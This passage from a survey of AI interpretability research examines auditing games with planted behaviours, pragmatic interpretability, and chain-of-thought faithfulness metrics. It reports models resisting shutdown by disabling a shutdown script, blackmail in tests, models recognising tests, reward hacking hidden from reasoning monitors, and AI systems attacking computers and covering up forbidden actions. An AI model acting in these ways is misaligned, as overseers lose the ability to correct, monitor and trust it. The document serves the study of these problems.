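| Gradient estimate using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The first column of results shows the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Patching each connection separately came first on GPT-2 but last on the known circuit, where it did worse than random choice. Using average activations made the gradient estimate slightly better on the known circuit and about ten times worse on GPT-2.

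Some of this may be an accident. Mueller and colleagues ran the slow patching method on fewer examples, and they had only one model with a known circuit. They also point out that patching connections one at a time can mispredict what happens when many change together. Still, the table leaves two troubling possibilities. The artificial model may be so unusual that we can learn little about GPT-2 from results on it, or methods may be able to score well on GPT-2 without finding its real circuit. We can't tell which from GPT-2 itself, because we don't know its real circuit.

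The second half of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers use a hypothesis in place of ground truth. They write down an algorithm that contains the variable and test it with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search generally did best, as expected, since it trains on the same measure. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

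No method did well at finding the variable for carrying a 1 in two-digit addition. On Llama, distributed alignment search matched the algorithm 54% of the time on average across layers, and on Gemma 2 all the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or that they may store it in a form these methods can't detect. The first possibility would fit the evidence that Claude doesn't add by the schoolbook method. With a compiled network, researchers could check which explanation was correct because they would already know the mechanism.

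### Whether results carry over to natural models

In AuditBench, how well a tool worked depended on how the researchers had planted the habit. With its best tool, continuing plain text, the agent found 86.6% of the habits in models that had learned them from documents and had received the weaker training not to confess. This probably has to do with the documents, since a model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour may well write something similar when asked to continue a text. Habits that arise by accident are not learned from such reports.

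For models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent perform worse. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret such models. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool that helps investigators find planted habits would help as much with behaviour that arises naturally.

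Planted habits may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow habit changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a habit that develops throughout training could be more spread out. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model, since nobody knows which kind will most resemble future models.

A second objection is that planting a habit doesn't reveal how the network carries it out. Suppose an Activation Oracle examines the model that favours Russia and describes it as weighing Russian interests before it answers. The researchers know the habit exists because they put it there, but the model might only have learned to choose certain phrases when a question mentions certain countries. Most auditing games therefore can't show whether a description of the mechanism is faithful. Compiled networks can, but they are the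 least like natural models.

Developers can also tune a method to the planted cases, deliberately or not. MechLight requires the competing answers in advance. Sun and colleagues' test supplies them, but a user's question usually doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing their tools. Their main example of a sparse autoencoder helping, the model built to oppose AI regulation, was one of those 12. Testing methods on cases that developers can't see partly solves this problem. Mueller and colleagues therefore keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public one.

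Defenders of artificial models treat them as easy cases where a method's failure is informative, even if success isn't enough to show that the method works. Lindner and colleagues describe compiled networks as a "minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results on a leading language model.

A method's failure on an artificial model is strong evidence against the method when the model is ordinary in the respects that matter to it. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT in the usual way and only added examples, so an oddity of the model is unlikely to explain why averaging gradients missed most of the planted tokens. The evidence is weaker for InterpBench, where gradient methods may have failed because the gradients were unusually small. Lindner and colleagues accept that some methods might depend on properties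 that only real models have. A failure should therefore count against a method once researchers have ruled out causes peculiar to the artificial model.

A tool's success should count for more if it holds when researchers build the model differently. On AuditBench models that had learned from documents, activation tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confessing was weak, but lowered it by 3.5 points when that training was strong.

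## The case for judging explanations by their use

In AuditBench, a tool did well if it helped an investigator find a planted habit, even if its output described the model badly. Some researchers would apply a similar standard to explanations in general. They think an explanation is good if people can use it to predict, correct or control the model, and that it doesn't have to be the one true account of the model's computation. They would therefore measure how well people do those tasks with the explanation.

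### Explanations as answers to questions

The idea of judging explanations by their use has roots in the philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that what counts as a good answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. Suppose a model recommends a nurse for a job. The hospital may ask why it preferred her to the other applicants, while the developer may ask why this version chose her when the previous version didn't. An answer that helps the hospital may be no use to the developer.

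*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on van Fraassen and other philosophers to argue that an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that answers chosen questions about a network. The questions can include what the network would output if somebody changed an activation. In this framework, the average error of an explanation $e$ of a network $N$ is

$$\text{error}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(N),\, q(e)\big)\big]$$

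Here $q(N)$ is the true answer to a question $q$ about the network, $q(e)$ is the answer the explanation gives, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The distribution $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up, so it represents what the explanation is for.

The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result from BERT with random weights. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success, although the network had learned nothing. The paper therefore recommends also running every method on a randomised copy of the network, to see how much of the result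 depends on what the real network learned.

### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that it had stopped. The team now starts from a goal for future AI systems, such as being able to test them without their behaving differently because they recognise the test. It then picks a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on current models, such as suppressing that behaviour in one of them. (These tasks stand in for a goal about future models, whereas the proxies in earlier sections stand in for faithfulness.)

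One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 improving. The team judged progress by how accurately a small number of active features could rebuild the original activations. The error fell, but the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error allowed anyone to do.

Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoder features once they tried to use them. They had predicted that a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The features were also poor at removing knowledge from a model. However, they helped reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal representations of whether a model knows facts about a given person or place. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders help when researchers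 don't know what they are looking for, but that much simpler methods work better when they do.

The team also thought that complete reverse-engineering was still a long way off. Sparse autoencoders leave a large, persistent error, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate. Current models also work through long chains of thought and many calls to outside tools, which most existing techniques handle badly.

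Meanwhile, crude methods were producing results. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. When they subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without working out how Sonnet recognised a test, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the pair of prompts.

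The DeepMind team's own example relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains of thought, not its activations. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been warned that the computer would shut it down if it asked for the next problem. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. The researchers read its chains of thought and concluded that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time. Nanda and colleagues write that they no longer consider methods that look inside a model inherently more rigorous.

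### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

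The team wants monitors that inspect activations directly, because a model's written reasoning may become a worse guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also wants to explain past incidents, because investigators need to know what led Claude and other AI systems to attack real people's computers and try to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

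The two teams agree that their work should be useful soon, but for different reasons. DeepMind's team was impressed by how much it could learn from chains of thought, while Anthropic's is preparing for a time when chains of thought reveal less. Usefulness also can't fully replace truth when explanations are used to investigate incidents. If investigators blame a confusing instruction when the real cause was a reward in training, developers will fix the wrong thing.

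### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a related case in their July 2026 position paper, but with doctors, regulators and applicants in mind more than researchers. They want developers to judge models' own explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for judging explanations by their use partly because existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. A model's answers and explanations both vary between runs, so a test of one run may be a poor guide to the next. Tests that alter the input can also make a model refuse to answer. The researchers recommend tests that allow for the variation between runs, which repeated sampling can do.

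They propose three uses for models' explanations. A model could put a technical explanation into words that non-experts can follow. It could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Or several models could argue for different positions while a group deliberates. To evaluate the second use, they suggest experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanations, measuring accuracy, time, workload and how often people overrule a correct answer. They haven't run any of these experiments.

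Herrewijnen and colleagues describe models' explanations as "questionably faithful, but potentially highly actionable", yet they also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Both statements are reasonable if they apply to different uses. A doctor can check whether a patient has the symptom that a model cites, and the symptom supports the diagnosis however the model came to mention it. But an applicant who wants to challenge a rejection needs to know what caused it, and a persuasive list of other reasons would make the challenge harder.

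Even in the doctor's case, an explanation could make the model's errors harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people often find models' explanations convincing when the answer is wrong. An experiment on decisions would have to include many wrong answers to detect this effect.

### How this differs from behavioural testing

Explanations also score well on behavioural tests when they help people predict a model's behaviour, but these tests use prediction as a sign of faithfulness. The study that introduced Normalized Simulatability Gain therefore checked whether explanations written by other models helped observers just as much, and counted only the small advantage of self-explanations as evidence of self-knowledge. Somebody who cared only about prediction wouldn't need this check, because they would use whichever explanation helped most, regardless of which model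 wrote it.

Few advocates of judging explanations by their use hold the strictest version of the view, in which an explanation need not be true. Nanda argues that researchers need objective tasks because it is very easy for them to fool themselves, and that tasks help them find insights that are true as well as useful. In his version, success at a task is evidence that an explanation is true. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary but not sufficient.

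### When the cases change

The main objection to the strict version is that an explanation can work on familiar cases and fail on new ones because it was false. GPT-3.5's choice of nurse shows how. It usually chose the younger applicant, a woman, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it usually chose the older one. Given its rates in that test, here is how often two simple explanations would mispredict its choice:

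| Explanation | Original pair | Genders swapped | Both equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers the younger applicant | 26% | 70% | 48% |
| It prefers the woman | 26% | 30% | 28% |

If a hospital's younger applicant always happened to be a woman, the hospital would find the two explanations equally useful. It would learn the difference only when a young man applied, and by then it might have spent months correcting for the wrong bias. In terms of the earlier formula, the explanations are equally useful under one choice of $\mu$ but not under another, and the one that stays more useful when $\mu$ changes identifies something that affected the choice of applicant.

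The shutdown experiment has a milder version of this problem. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change to the instructions. Nanda and colleagues speculate that models trained for coding may be drawn to anything that resembles a coding puzzle, but they couldn't investigate because the models are closed. Palisade's finding shows that a fix can work every time on one model without providing a general explanation of why models resist shutdown, though it doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues' explanation of Gemini's behaviour.

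A tool can fail in the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of their post, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more the task is likely to diverge from the goal it represents.

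### Success for the wrong reason

A tool can also produce a useful result without working the way its users think. The 8% rate in Sonnet 4.5 matters because it seems to show what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. But the direction the researchers subtracted might also have been tied to concepts connected with misbehaviour. Changing it would then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, and the 8% rate would be little evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check.

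The result is also harder to interpret because, according to the researchers' account, several other directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but didn't make it resort to blackmail. Those directions may have removed only the mentions of tests and left the suspicion itself in place, or the direction that did lead to blackmail may have changed something besides suspicion. The researchers can't use the rate of misbehaviour to decide between these explanations, because that rate is what they are trying to interpret.

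Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training of Natural Language Autoencoders doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the descriptions do contain false claims. Yet AI agents that used the autoencoders did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model writing the descriptions may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

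How much a false description matters depends on how it is used. An investigator who treats descriptions as leads can tolerate some false ones, because the next step is to look for other evidence. When Claude answered in Russian, for example, researchers looked for that evidence in the training data. An automatic monitor that blocked a model's actions based on one description would act without checking for other evidence.

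### The advocates' answers

Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy task can mislead. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method might succeed at the task without serving the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a task that no longer tracks the goal.

Proponents also argue that a task can test understanding. If researchers understand why a model does something, they should be able to predict the effect of a new intervention. In one project, researchers found sparse autoencoder features that seemed to indicate whether a name was familiar to a model. Manipulating these features made the model produce made-up facts about unfamiliar people, or answer "I don't know" about familiar ones. Many interventions could disrupt a model's "I don't know" answers, so the disruption alone would be weak evidence. But the researchers found these features without reference to such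 answers, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The strongest answer from those who judge explanations by their use is to test explanations on surprising predictions, but this gives up the strict version of the view. A surprising prediction is a good test because a false explanation would probably get it wrong, so the task checks whether the explanation is true.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* handles new cases by asking researchers to declare in advance which questions an explanation should answer, and to report its remaining error and their uncertainty. A hospital could then see that nobody had tested the explanation on young men. This keeps researchers from claiming too much, but it can't help with cases that nobody anticipates. Knowing the mechanism sometimes helps with those cases. For example, once researchers knew that some models look only one digit ahead for a carry,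 they could work out which sums those models would get wrong.

Advocates finally answer that such knowledge is rarely available for the behaviour that matters most, and that partial understanding has already been useful. Nanda and colleagues reply "Maybe?" to the charge that they are giving up, at least on complete reverse-engineering, though they still consider it one of several approaches worth trying. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work to be of practical use within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests that these researchers pause after about two weeks and look for a task that would show whether they have found anything.

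Some researchers also dispute that full understanding is so distant. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that networks are much easier to read than the field believed. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. Even when we know what each neuron responds to, an explanation of a particular answer still has to show how thousands of neurons combined to produce it.

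## Whether behavioural tests pick out the real reason

Parcalabescu and Frank argued that behavioural tests don't measure faithfulness. Each test compares one piece of a model's output with another, such as an explanation with the answer to an edited question. If the two fit together, the model is self-consistent, but its explanation may still misdescribe its computation.

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was consistent with its answers but wrong about its method. A model can also explain itself accurately and then behave inconsistently with that explanation. For example, it might correctly report that it based a diagnosis on a patient's fever, then give the same diagnosis to a similar patient without a fever because it picks its words partly at random. A behavioural test would mark the accurate report as unfaithful.

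### Self-consistency as a goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that self-consistency is worth training for in its own right. Developers usually train a model on one input at a time, so the training can't register a conflict between two answers. If a model flatters two users with opposite opinions, each reply may look fine separately. They would add a term that compares answers to related inputs:

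$$\max_{\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual training objective and $\lambda$ for how much consistency counts. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y$ to the related inputs $x$ are consistent and −1 if they aren't. To apply this to a chain of thought, researchers change a factor that was decisive according to the chain. Then $\phi$ is 0 if the chain explains the difference between the model's two answers.

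Training can raise this score by changing the model's explanations or its behaviour. If a model denied considering gender, developers could train it until gender no longer affected its choices. This would make the hospital's model fairer and its denial more accurate. One of Pres and colleagues' examples also goes beyond text by asking the model to explain what activation patching would do to its output.

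They acknowledge that a model can avoid contradicting itself by being vague, so they would continue to reward specific and helpful answers. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made flattery worse in models built for the experiment.

These are good reasons to want self-consistent models, but they don't answer Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism. An applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her needs the actual cause. To find out whether behavioural tests can identify that cause, researchers need models whose reasons they already know.

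### Two copies of a model with different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such models by editing what a model takes to be true. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, works as follows:

1. Take a fact, such as that Rihanna is a singer. Edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another copy to treat her as a lawyer.
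2. Ask both copies whether Rihanna is a singer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each copy: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".
4. Use a faithfulness metric to score both explanations for the first copy. The metric succeeds if it gives the researcher explanation the higher score.

A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which it succeeds:

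$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}\big[F(u) > F(v)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the explanation that matches the edited copy, $v$ is the one that doesn't, and $F$ is the metric. A metric that assigned random scores on a fine scale would get about 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The simplest of their four tasks was fact-checking. In the counting task, a model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An unedited copy of the model answers two, and so does a copy edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture. The third task used multi-step questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and the fourth used analogies between cities and countries.

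The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to reasons written after an answer and to chains of thought.

| Metric | Facts | Counting | Several steps | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| CC-SHAP, later reason | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
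| CC-SHAP, chain | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.32 / 0.94 |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Chain replaced with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.51 |

No metric significantly beat 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing, which rewords the chain and counts it as faithful if the answer stays the same, came closest. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, significantly in five. Even paraphrasing picked the wrong explanation about four times in ten. Replacing the chain with dots scored 0.82 on Qwen's facts but 0.28 on Gemma's, where it picked the wrong explanation most of the time, so a good score on one model is little evidence of a good score on another.

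The multi-step task had only 200 questions. With so few, a metric no better than chance would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of experiments, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence against any metric having a small real advantage.

### Scores near zero

Those metrics could score near zero without preferring the wrong explanation, because the formula requires the matching explanation to score strictly higher and so counts a tie as a failure. The inserted-word test passes every explanation unless the new word changes the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava inserted random adjectives and adverbs, which rarely change the answer, so nearly all pairs would have tied.

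The 0.5 baseline is also wrong for a metric that can only pass or fail an explanation. If a coin toss determined each result, the metric would succeed on only a quarter of the pairs, because success requires the matching explanation to pass and the other to fail. If ties counted as half a success, and every pair on which simulatability did not succeed was a tie, its score on Qwen's facts would rise from 0.013 to 0.507.

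Simulatability was also at a disadvantage because its observer, a small Llama model, had to predict the edited copy's answer to the same question. Both explanations imply that Rihanna is not a singer, so both lead to the same prediction. Normalized Simulatability Gain avoids this problem because its observer predicts the answer to a different question. For example, if the observer had to predict whether the first copy would call Rihanna a researcher, only the matching explanation would help.

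Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no versions of four chain-of-thought tests with continuous versions, which measure how far the answer's probability moves. The continuous versions scored higher in all 16 comparisons, which they take as support for using them. But breaking ties at random would also raise a score from near zero to about 0.5, and 5 of the 16 continuous versions still scored below 0.5. The best evidence for the continuous versions is from Qwen's facts, where the early answering test's score rose from 0.03 to 0.75.

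### Whether the edits worked

The results also depend on whether each edit changed the model's reason. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation's text each edited copy predicted better. It was nearly always the matching explanation for facts, but less than half the time for analogies.

In the analogy task, a model had to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with Tonga or France. One copy of the model had the correct capitals. Zaman and Srivastava edited the other to treat Paris as a French city but not the capital. The edited copy should therefore have relied on Paris being a French city, but it probably still associated Paris with being the capital, since the edit contradicted a well-known fact. This makes the task's labels unreliable, along with CC-SHAP's scores of 0.90 and 0.94 for Gemma, the highest in the table. When the analogy task is excluded, paraphrasing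 scored significantly above 0.5 in four of six cases.

Even a successful edit may not have tested what it was meant to test. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by putting the new fact at the start of its prompt. The matching explanation therefore agreed with a sentence in the prompt, and a metric could succeed just by detecting that agreement.

They also tried changing Qwen's weights, which leaves no such sentence in the prompt. The score for paraphrasing fell from 0.56 to 0.48 on facts and from 0.61 to 0.49 on counting, and the score for replacing the chain with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.46 on facts. The metrics may have depended on the sentence in the prompt, or the changes to the weights may have been less effective.

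Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference, because the two sets of scores correlate strongly (0.91 for facts). But this correlation comes from two of the eight pairs of scores, which are close to zero under both methods. Among the other six pairs, the correlation is about −0.4, which is no evidence of agreement, though six points are too few to show that the methods disagree.

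Paraphrasing gave more encouraging results on larger models. On a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, paraphrasing scored 0.75 on facts, 0.94 on counting and 0.62 on questions with several steps, but only 0.40 on analogies. The edits seemed to be more reliable in larger models, so the low score on analogies may not be entirely due to poor labels. Across the metrics, however, Zaman and Srivastava found no consistent trend with model size.

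### Training on one test and checking the others

If the tests all measure faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* introduces a framework for checking this, called FaithMATE. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring chain, in some runs also teaching it to avoid the lowest-scoring one. Finally, they measured how much each of the other metrics changed:

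$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c)$$

Here $f_i$ is the metric they trained on, $f_j$ is another metric, and $c$ and $c'$ are chains from before and after training. They used three small open models, a set of school science questions, and a set of logic problems.

Four of the metrics edit the chain of thought: early answering, added mistakes, paraphrasing and replacement with dots. When the researchers trained on one of these, another improved in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic problems. If improvements and declines were equally likely, we would expect about 36 improvements in each set. The metrics therefore overlap, but some gains on one came with losses on another.

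For example, a model does well on the added-mistakes test if its answer changes when the chain of thought changes, but on the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same. A model with a perfect chain could do well on both, because a mistake changes the chain's meaning and a paraphrase doesn't. But training that only made the answer more sensitive to the text could improve the added-mistakes score and lower the paraphrasing score.

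The unlearning test transferred more consistently. Training on it improved scores on the four edited-chain tests and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases, and training on an edited-chain test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. But the gains were small. On the science questions, the share of sentences whose unlearning changed the answer rose by 0.04 after training on replacement with dots, about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test itself.

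The researchers conclude that the metrics capture partly different properties and recommend reporting several. They also compared the chains before and after training. When scores on several edited-chain tests rose together, it was usually because the reasoning matched the answer better. Scores on the unlearning test rose because the chains stated relevant facts more explicitly.

The tests disagree, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Even if they agreed, they might not be measuring faithfulness, because two tests can share an error. If training makes a model copy the last line of its chain of thought more reliably, several scores could rise without the chain becoming a better account of how the model reached that line.

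### Labels from people who read the chains

Other researchers check metrics against human judgements. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful to the model's internal reasoning.

The experts couldn't see that reasoning. Shen and colleagues call it unobservable and use signs in the text as "practical substitutes" for it. They divide unfaithful chains into those that justify an answer chosen in advance and those whose steps don't connect properly. They list eight signs across the two groups, and the most common were skipped steps (24%) and one-sided selection of evidence (20%).

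Some signs are real evidence about the computation. If a chain works out that the answer is 12 and the model then answers 15, something other than the written steps must have affected the answer. Other signs could lead the experts to the wrong label. For example, if a model goes straight from the film *Persona* to its director's country, a chain that skips the director is accurate, but an expert could label it unfaithful because of the gap. Claude's schoolbook account of addition has no gaps or contradictions, so an expert would probably wrongly label it faithful.

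Anyone who labels chains by reading them risks measuring plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Agreement between the experts doesn't remove this risk, because two people can agree completely about how a text reads without knowing what produced it. The experts' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between 81 and 97 out of 100, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

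*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to label chains in a similar way. The prompt allows a third label, "uncertain", for steps whose faithfulness can't be determined from the text, but the overall verdict must still be yes or no. The third label is sensible, though a strict labeller would have to use it for nearly every step.

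### Right answers and wrong answers

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) reanalysed the labels. In the version it used, the experts had called 45% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of chains with right answers, and 69% of the chains they called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer.

They measured how well various signals predicted the labels. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table covers the 633 chains for which they had every signal.

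| Signal of unfaithfulness | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |
| Removing steps changes the answer little | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Steps don't follow from earlier text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the chain unfaithful | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Angdembay and colleagues found that knowing only whether an answer was wrong predicted the faithfulness labels at least as well as any of the metrics did. When the answer was right, some metrics could partly distinguish faithful reasoning from justifications written to fit the answer, but when it was wrong, no metric did detectably better than chance at distinguishing honest mistakes from unfaithful ones. The language model that judged the reasoning chains did better than the metrics on both right and wrong answers, though it was also weaker on wrong ones.

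The metric that removes steps treats a chain as faithful if the answer's probability changes a lot when a step is missing, but the probability changed less for the chains that the experts called faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out a missing step more easily if it can really solve the problem than if it wrote an argument to reach a given answer. The metric therefore seems to measure how much the answer depends on the text, which Lanham and colleagues had already distinguished from faithfulness.

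But these results don't show whether the metric or the labels are at fault. GPT-4o-mini and the experts both judged the chains by reading them, so we would expect them to agree even if both were judging plausibility. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the experts probably knew which answers were correct. The labels also vary between versions. Shen and colleagues count 185 unfaithful chains with right answers in their paper, but the later release has 107. Under the earlier counts, only 52% of unfaithful chains ended in a wrong answer.

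To avoid relying on the experts, Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B hints towards the right answer on problems the models had got wrong. They kept the chains that reached that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains for problems the models had solved without help. The step-removal metric again pointed in the wrong direction, scoring 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen.

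This is also weaker evidence than it seems. The models could solve the comparison problems unaided, so we would expect them to recover from a missing step. When the researchers asked the original questions again without hints, the models solved 59% of the problems they had supposedly failed. So in many cases the hint may not have been the reason for the better answer.

One result suggests that the experts' labels reflect more than how the text looks. The researchers trained a probe on Llama's activations from the hint experiment, and it could partly distinguish honest from unfaithful mistakes in the experts' data (0.62 on average across layers). Neither a text-only classifier nor a probe trained on chains Llama wrote when told to justify a given answer could do this. The finding needs repeating, because in Qwen the same transfer from maths hints failed, although transfer from logic hints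 succeeded.

### Tasks with a step that the model can't skip

A task can supply better ground truth if reaching its answer requires certain intermediate results. Suppose a prompt describes 20 numbered boxes. Each contains a ball of a different colour and a slip with the number of another box. The model must start at box 7, follow four slips and name the colour of the ball in the last box.

If the slips lead from box 7 through boxes 12, 3 and 18 to box 5, which contains a green ball, a model that answers "green" must have used the slips in boxes 7, 12, 3 and 18, unless it guessed. Repeating the task with new random slips would rule out guessing. An explanation that includes box 9 in the path is then false, however sensible it looks.

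In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) use tasks with necessary steps to provide a ground truth. Angdembay and colleagues report that, in this study, metrics based on editing the chain can score below chance against that ground truth. This is stronger evidence against the metrics than their disagreement with FaithCoT-Bench, because the ground truth doesn't depend on how a chain reads.

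Such tasks show which information a model used but not its whole method. The model could follow the slips one at a time, or work out where pairs of slips lead and combine the results. Also, few questions that matter to a hospital have steps that a model must take to answer them, since it could choose one nurse over another for many reasons.

### When training changes what a model mentions

Researchers who train models to score well on a test also need to check that the training changed more than the wording. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example about reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task.

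Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less often.

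A monitor that counted mentions of hacking would have shown an improvement. Google's researchers could see otherwise because they also counted features of the solutions themselves, although these features are only a proxy for hacking. A test can therefore expose this kind of change only if it compares what a model mentions with independent evidence of what it did.

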